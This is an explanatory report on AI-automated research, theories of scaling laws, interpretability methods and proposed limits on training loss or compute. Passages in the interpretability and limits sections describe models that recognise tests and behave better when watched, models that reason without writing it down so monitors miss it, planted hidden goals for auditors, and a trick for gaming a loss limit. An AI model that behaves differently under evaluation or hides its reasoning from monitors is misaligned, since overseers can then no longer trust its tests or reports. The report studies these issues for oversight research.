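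OpenAI's figures mostly describe research activity. By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person in its research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown a lot, so the increase in experiments wasn't all due to AI. Agents also needed supervision, with someone stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

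### The quality of AI-run research

More experiments help only if they test worthwhile ideas and someone interprets the results correctly. When Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor.

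Reusing ideas does little harm in trial and error, because selection can find a good combination among many unoriginal ones. Relying on first attempts is worse, because it gives up the main advantage of running many trials. A developer can partly fix this by writing software that makes agents try again and compares the scores, but software that decides which result is important is harder to write. Epoch AI's tasks also come from a research group that studies AI rather than a company that trains leading models, so they may not show how well agents do in a laboratory built around agents.

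AI agents have also had clear successes. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improved algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1%. But METR warns in a 2026 research note that people report successes more often than failures, and that these contributions are hard to compare with the human effort they would have replaced.

### What the speed-up shows about bottlenecks

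If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra explains that capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double total growth. Improving methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, labour must rise ninefold to triple the rate at which methods improve.

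Cotra puts the figure at about ten, after allowing for uncertainty in these inputs and for ideas getting harder to find. To reach it, each researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast. A team of ten people would fall short because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a 12-fold gain from its internal models, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

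Code output gives another rough check. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do. A commenter pointed out that if researchers had spent half their time on other work and needed it in a fixed proportion to code, even instantaneous coding could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold rise in code means that they can partly replace the other work with code, or that much of the new code adds little. Another commenter described how the new code could add little: a team tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

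Davidson first responded to METR's study on November 12, saying that the speed-up "rules out" strong views about bottlenecks. Six days later, he said only that it counts against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He finds a moderate view more plausible, in which compute eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. A doubling can't test that view because it is still below the limit.

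The table of elasticities supports this distinction. No amount of labour would triple research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but 26 times as much labour would triple it at 0.7. METR's estimate could therefore be right at 0.7, even though progress could never get much faster than it is now.

There are good reasons to doubt even Davidson's limited conclusion. If the true speed-up is METR's lower figure of 1.4, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which is possible with nine times the labour if the elasticity is 0.5. The conclusion also depends on METR's redacted judgement that AI caused most of the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Davidson recognises that faster hiring or more compute for experiments could also have contributed. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing during the period. If many methods help only in larger models, the same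 researchers might have achieved much less with a fixed supply of chips.

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson considers the evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to think progress would then keep accelerating.

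### Whether understanding falls further behind

Automated research could easily widen the gap between what developers can build and what they understand. An agent that tests a change and finds that the loss falls can keep the change without explaining it, as human researchers did with gating and batch normalization. People also have less chance to follow the work when agents put in three-quarters of the hours, as in OpenAI's research organisation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, says some observers expected automation to make AI harder for people to understand and control, while others thought it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

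AI could also speed up theory. Theorems about training are mathematics, a field where AI systems have already solved famous open problems with proofs that a computer can check. Many experiments that test an explanation also take little compute, so an agent could run hundreds of tests like the one in which Santurkar and colleagues added noise to networks with batch normalization.

Choosing what to prove is the difficult part. A theorem about two-layer networks with random inputs may be correct but irrelevant to a large language model, and no proof checker can detect that. Hong's models had trouble picking out key findings, which suggests that agents are still weak at this kind of judgement.

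OpenAI's data on how researchers use agents show that use increased in every category of research work between January and August 2026, including the analysis of experiments and models. The categories don't distinguish explaining a result from just checking whether a score went up. High-level planning remained a tiny share of use, so people were still choosing the questions. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also work on alignment, but says it cannot assume that safety research will keep pace with capabilities.

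Companies have a commercial reason to develop a theory of which small-scale results carry over to large models, because it could save them millions of experiments. They have less to gain, at least in the short term, from knowing how a finished model produces its answers, because they can sell a model that performs well without knowing that.

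## What theories of deep learning explain and predict

A scaling law describes how fast loss falls, but not why it follows a power law or why the exponent has the value it does. At an exponent of 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut the part of the loss that depends on parameter count by 54%, while at 0.076 they cut it by only 16%. If theorists could derive the exponent from the training text, developers would know how much a larger model would reduce the loss without first training a series of small ones. Since 2020, theorists have proposed several explanations, which differ on what sets the exponent.

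### Dividing a surface into smaller regions

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their size suggests. A photograph may have a million pixels, but a program that recognises chairs needs to track only a few features, such as shape and viewing angle. The possible combinations of these features form a surface, or manifold, whose dimension *d* is the number of features that can vary independently.

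A network with *N* parameters divides this surface into about *N* regions and makes a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a region is then proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). The error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve grows as the square of the region's width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. This gives

reducible loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

| Dimension *d* | Exponent 4/*d* | Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss |
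|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times as many |
| 12 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 10,000 times |
| 90 | 0.044 | about 6 million times |

The argument assumes that the right answer changes smoothly across the surface and that training data are effectively unlimited. It may also explain why scaling laws hold over a wide range of model sizes. When *d* is large, even an enormous increase in parameters makes the regions only a little narrower, so nothing changes abruptly.

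Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks in which "student" networks of various sizes learned to copy a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated *d* from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate matched the value implied by the exponent almost exactly.

The theory fitted language much less well. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan's 2020 experiments implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90 in GPT-type models. The theory allows for this, because 4/*d* is only a minimum for the exponent and data with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But with a dimension of 90, any exponent above 0.044 would have been consistent with the theory. Hoffmann's later exponent of 0.34, which comes from a formula with a floor on the loss, implies a dimension of only about 12, even further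 from the measurement.

### Scarce and plentiful resources

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to the amount of data and distinguished this from another effect, which appears when wider and wider networks are trained on the same 10,000 images. The loss approaches a fixed value because the number of images eventually limits it. The gap between the loss and that value halves each time the width doubles, an exponent of 1, whatever the images show. This follows as long as networks approach a well-defined limit smoothly as they get wider. Bahri and colleagues found this exponent with several network designs and image datasets.

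The exponent for the scarce resource is smaller and depends on the data. The formula 4/*d* again worked for teacher and student networks, but on standard image datasets the relationship was "less clear". Bahri and colleagues found that the inputs affect the exponent more than the labels do. Merging an image dataset's categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it substantially.

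*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analysed simpler, linear models and showed that both kinds of exponent occur together, one for the bottleneck and the other for everything else. Hoffmann's exponents for parameters and text are both far below 1, which makes sense if developers balance the two so that neither is plentiful.

### Learning one skill at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. It either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that the *k*th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first *n* skills still loses accuracy wherever a rarer one would help. Adding up those losses gives

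reducible loss ∝ *n*^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size at the same exponent, α.

The model also predicts an exponent for training text. Suppose a network needs 10,000 examples to learn any skill. It would need 10 billion tokens to learn a skill that helps with one token in a million, and a trillion to learn one that helps with one token in 100 million. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for text is then α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Hoffmann's published value of 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for text, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. But Besiroglu's refit gives 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for text, and the fitted value is 0.37.

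Unlike the theories based on surfaces, this one explains how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask required a network to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Networks went from failure to success on each subtask at a particular network size, but the average loss fell smoothly.

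Evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia series, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, so predicting a typical token would have to draw on many skills. Michaud and colleagues looked for individual skills in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose loss depended on the parameters in similar ways. The tokens in one group all continued number sequences.

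If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the prediction but barely tests it, since a slope of −1.24 implies a loss exponent of 0.24, about three times the 0.083 the researchers measured for Pythia. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

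### Overlapping representations

The loss may follow a power law without a power law in the data. The random walks in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* had no obvious power-law structure, yet the loss of models trained on them followed power laws.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation that depends much less on the data. A language model represents more than 50,000 tokens as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere, which is called superposition. When many directions share a space of *m* dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*. Doubling the network's width, *m*, should therefore halve the loss from interference over a wide range of token frequencies.

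Liu and colleagues varied the amount of overlap in a small artificial model. With little overlap, the frequencies determined the exponent, as in the quantization model, but with heavy overlap the exponent stayed close to 1. They found heavy overlap in four families of open language models, where the measured exponent for width was 0.91.

But developers need the exponent for total parameters, which Liu and colleagues cannot predict because they don't know how loss depends on depth. In Hoffmann's models, parameter count grew roughly as width to the power 2.5, so an exponent of 1 for width would mean 0.40 for parameters, somewhat above the fitted 0.34. This conversion relies on the model shapes that developers happened to choose, so the 0.40 isn't derived from first principles.

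### Predicting an exponent from text

In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted scaling exponents for real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, without adjusting any constant to fit the scaling curve. They used two properties of the text. First, uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor as a model sees more of the preceding text, and with *n* preceding tokens the uncertainty above that floor shrinks as *n*^(−γ). Second, the statistical link between two tokens *n* positions apart weakens as *n*^(−β).

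In a collection of *P* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about *P*^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use links only up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)), and more training text lets it use a longer stretch of context. Putting that distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

reducible loss ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model can use 3.7 times as much context, and its reducible loss falls by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on both collections and found exponents consistent with the predictions.

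This is the strongest result so far on the origin of the exponent, but it covers a small part of what developers need. It applies when the amount of training text is the only limit on performance. The models tested could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while leading models accept more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to measure γ with trained models, because long passages are too varied to count, so the prediction still requires training a reasonably good model first.

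The theory can also suggest where a trend will change, which a fitted curve can't. In WikiText, the links between tokens weaken at a different rate once the tokens are more than about 32 apart. If the formula still holds at those distances, the scaling law should bend once models are trained on enough text to use longer context.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Theory has had a clearer effect on how developers choose training settings. The best learning rate normally changes with the network's size. In a simple image classifier, the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the small network's best rate worked very badly in the large one.

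The problem comes from how units add up their inputs. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A hundred contributions of size 1 add up to about 10, and 10,000 add up to about 100. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce one another. A hundred changes of 0.01 add up to 1, but 10,000 add up to 100. A learning rate that suits a narrow network is therefore too high for a wide one. Lowering it for every layer doesn't help, because the layer that reads in the tokens doesn't have this problem and would then hardly learn.

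Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, used a theory of infinitely wide networks to give each layer its own rule, called maximal update parametrization or μP. One step then changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. These are the main adjustments for a network 16 times as wide, trained with the common optimizer Adam:

| Setting | Usual practice | μP |
|---|---|---|
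| Learning rate of the input layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Learning rate of the hidden layers | Unchanged | 1/16 |
| Learning rate of the output layer | Unchanged | 1/16 |
| Typical size of the output layer's initial weights | 1/4 | 1/16 |

A developer can then tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on tests as a published GPT-3 model twice its size. However, the comparison model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and it also used lower numerical precision.

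An experiment with BERT, an earlier language model, shows the saving more clearly. Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a small version, using about as much computing power as training the large version once. Trying them all at full size would have taken more than 200 times as much. The large model still had a lower loss than the well-tuned model they compared it with.

Many open models have since used variants of μP, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). Commercial developers probably use similar methods. Configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites a key paper on it.

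But the theory explains at best part of why the method works. Kosson and colleagues found that its assumption about coordinated changes held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide networks no longer needed smaller updates, and weight decay, in the variant that works best with μP, gradually cancelled the reduction in update size. The researchers could get most of the method's benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start. As with batch normalization, theorists had found a useful method, but later experiments undermined their explanation of it.

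Yang and colleagues also recognised that they could not explain why the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the loss keeps improving as the network gets wider. If both stopped changing at the same width, there would be no reason to train a wider network.

### Whether a general theory is forming

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory. One of their best examples is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current parameters. In a simple valley with sharpness *c*, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*c*. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At a sharpness of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further away. The boundary between the two cases is a sharpness of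 2/η, which is 200 here.

When researchers train networks on all the data at every step, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there, and training continues to work. Theorists have since explained why it stays there. Growing oscillations in the parameters push them towards flatter regions, and equations based on this closely match the path that real networks take. It is less clear why sharpness rises. Theorists have also not fully extended this explanation to training on small batches or to optimizers like Adam, which developers use for large models.

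Other theorists describe a wider gap. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how theoretical models of scaling carry over to large language models. Enoch and Dohmatob wrote in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026) that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings". They derived exact laws that closely matched experiments on real text, but for a model that predicts each token only from the previous one.

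Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of large language models is a long way off. Their list of ten open problems includes predicting scaling exponents and explaining why some optimizers work better than others, and they expect solutions within a decade. They respond to the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that researchers have only recently had successful networks to study, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is reasonable, but it is more a reason to be patient than a reason to be confident that a theory will come. The best evidence for their optimism is that theorists now make claims precise enough for experiments to check. For example, Cagnetta's predicted exponents agreed with the measured ones, and Kosson's measurements contradicted an assumption behind μP.

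### New designs and new abilities

Developers cannot yet use any of these theories to choose which new network design to try. Sharma and Kaplan consider a design better if it represents the data on a surface of lower dimension, but they can measure that dimension only after training. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) explains how deep networks can efficiently represent complicated functions built from simple parts, but it is much less clear how training finds such representations.

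Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep designs may have the same exponent on a given body of text. If so, a better design would lower the loss curve without making it steeper. They also say an undiscovered class of designs might have a better exponent, because convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, learned some artificial languages from less data than transformers did. But their theory doesn't show how to find such a design for real text.

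Most of these theories also predict only the average loss, not when a particular ability will appear. The quantization model could in principle be used to forecast an ability, which Michaud and colleagues suggest doing by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That works only for skills that people can already identify and count. Their method for finding skills used tokens that a model already predicted well, so it could not reveal a skill that no model had learned. The quantization model also describes learning from a fixed body of text, so it leaves out abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning.

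## How much is known about what happens inside models

Theories of training mostly don't address how a finished model produces a particular answer. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He hoped that interpretability research would change this. Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki.

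By December 2026, researchers could read some of what happens inside a large model, and Anthropic was using their tools to monitor its own models. Nobody could fully explain how such a model works.

### Why a model is hard to read

Developers can read every number in a model, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. In a language model, a neuron is a single unit that produces one number for each token. A typical neuron has several apparently unrelated functions, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, so a high value didn't show which was in the picture.

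The usual explanation is superposition, which here means that many concepts share a smaller number of neurons. In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean either a cat or rain, but the two neurons together identify any single concept. If all three concepts are present, their values add up to zero, the same as if none were. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. A large model represents concepts this way with thousands of neurons in each layer, and nobody has a list of the concepts.

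Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. The early image model had design faults that made its last layers hard to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

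Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Many functions that look unrelated turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start, because a model's answer depends on many neurons acting together.

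### Splitting activity into features

Researchers who accept superposition try to recover the hidden concepts with a second, smaller network. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, which they build as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the values in one layer for each token.
2. An encoder converts each list of values into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero.
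3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original values from the few features that are active.
4. A training program adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt values accurate while keeping few features active.
5. Researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "Texas".

The training program minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

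where the penalty rises with the number and strength of active features, and researchers choose λ. Suppose one description of a token's values uses 20 features and has an error of 5, while another uses 200 features and has an error of 2. If the penalty is just the number of active features, the second description wins at λ = 0.01, with a total of 4.0 against 5.2. At λ = 0.1, the first wins, with 7 against 22. The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on how much accuracy they will give up for a simpler description.

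A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present in a layer but not how the model computes with them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers could then replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features and run the result as a "replacement model".

Researchers built replacement models for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. The Haiku replacements used up to 30 million features. The small model's best replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on text that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence.

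### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one output token. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's errors on that prompt so that its output exactly matches the original model's. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

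With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of the earlier features' activities, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 0.8. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program prunes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group the remaining nodes, usually hundreds, by hand.

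Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed two paths to the answer. One was a memorised link that went straight from Dallas to Austin. In the other, the model worked out the state first. Its "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

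The researchers then tested this account by changing the activity inside Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

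The third test is the most convincing. The researchers inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model named California's capital even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the technique holds some earlier layers fixed, which guarantees part of the agreement with the graph.

The same method revealed planning in poetry. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, and suppressing them there changed that line's final word. Such features appeared in about half of the poems studied. The model may not always plan, or the features identified may not capture every planned word.

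These examples were the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got insight that was satisfying by their own standard on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The first graphs showed what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention patterns. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, but the models they name have only about one to four billion parameters.

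### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe internal activity in words, without tracing each step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into the values. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt values are close to the originals, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild them, much as the features do in a sparse autoencoder.

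Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

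But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a description could get one important detail right, invent the rest and still score fairly well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description, so the tool might invent the reasoning it is supposed to monitor. That is a good reason to check a description, as Anthropic's researchers did, before treating it as a finding.

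The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed rule per layer for converting activity into words. Some positions add mostly noise, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced by grouping similar activity, fitting a separate table to each group and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. Their version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, but they describe the work as preliminary.

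### The turn to narrower aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. They now choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works.

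Their experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. They had spent much of 2024 making the reconstructions more accurate, but they couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from practical tests, where they had expected a classifier built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but concluded that the results didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

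They illustrate their approach with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

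Neel Nanda and the team he leads don't rule out full reverse-engineering, but they consider it one bet among several. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin wrote more strongly that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic's monitors already use such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

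The change also reflects a new need, because developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

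It is too early to say whether Anthropic will meet its 2027 target. The target is also hard to check, because nobody can tell whether a tool detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many problems the model has.

### Whether understanding is falling behind

Researchers have no agreed scale for understanding. The available figures range from under 5% to about 90%, because each measures something different:

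| What the figure measures | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron responses with one main function in Qwen3-32B (Cammarata) | About 90% | How neurons combine to produce an answer |
| Next tokens on which a readable replacement matches a small model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 50% | Whether the two use the same mechanism |
| Prompts on which a graph gives satisfying insight into Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | About 25% | Most of the mechanisms at work on those prompts |
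| Computation that researchers understand in leading models (Longterm Wiki) | Under 5% | Any agreed way to count the total |

A simplified model with only a small error can also be missing a lot. testingthewaters cites a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, Hoffmann's formula implies that a rise of that size is equivalent to losing about six-sevenths of the training compute. The weak activity may therefore include much of what separates a leading model from one a generation older.

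In some ways, researchers' understanding of models is catching up. The circuit-tracing papers appeared five months after Haiku's release, but Anthropic used its text descriptions on Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers can now examine a leading model in time to affect how the company uses it, though in less mechanistic detail than circuit tracing provides.

But models have also become harder to explain. An attribution graph covers one output token, and a reasoning model may write 14,000 tokens to answer one question, so a full trace would need 14,000 graphs, each with hundreds of nodes. An agent also calls other programs and reacts to their results, so much of what shapes its behaviour lies outside any single run of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations,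 covers the many problems the field considers unsolved.

Researchers could track the gap by testing what their understanding lets them do. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and auditors who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Repeating this on each new generation of models, with the same number of auditors and hours, would give a trend. If auditors found 16 of 20 hidden goals in one generation and only 10 in the next, understanding would be falling behind on that test. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the success rate would probably be too high, but the trend could still be informative.

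No company publishes a trend in how much it knows about what happens inside its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The oversight measure comes closest, but a company can watch an agent and stop it without knowing why it acted as it did.

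### Limits on loss

If understanding is falling behind, developers could hold back capability until it catches up. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. No company would go beyond a limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects those monitors to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests.

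Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but he objects to using loss alone. A limit on loss doesn't cover what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Such a limit could also make training riskier. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warns that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

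A company that stored up better methods could move very fast once the limit rose. After a one-year pause, for example, it could apply a year's worth of better methods and extra compute in a single training run. Rivals might also steal the stored methods during the pause.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat such a limit by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its average loss would rise by about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76, roughly the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors would notice this trick, but less obvious ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

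Different tokenizers make loss per token hard to compare between labs, even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token, so a single limit on that measure would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had not proposed a specific formula and that correcting for this would be easy. The correction probably would be easy, since measuring loss per byte would avoid the problem.

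Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because delay is useful and companies could improve the rules later. Their more serious worry is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would come too late.

### Limits on compute

Existing laws set their thresholds by compute instead of loss. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about their new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must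 also publish a safety framework.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Pachocki's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | A level of loss, with other measurements |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts its compute | Counts its compute | Covered only by the other measurements |
| As methods improve | More capable models stay below the threshold | The same | Models reach the limit with less compute |
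| After crossing | Safety duties | Publication and reporting duties | Not allowed until researchers reach the milestone |

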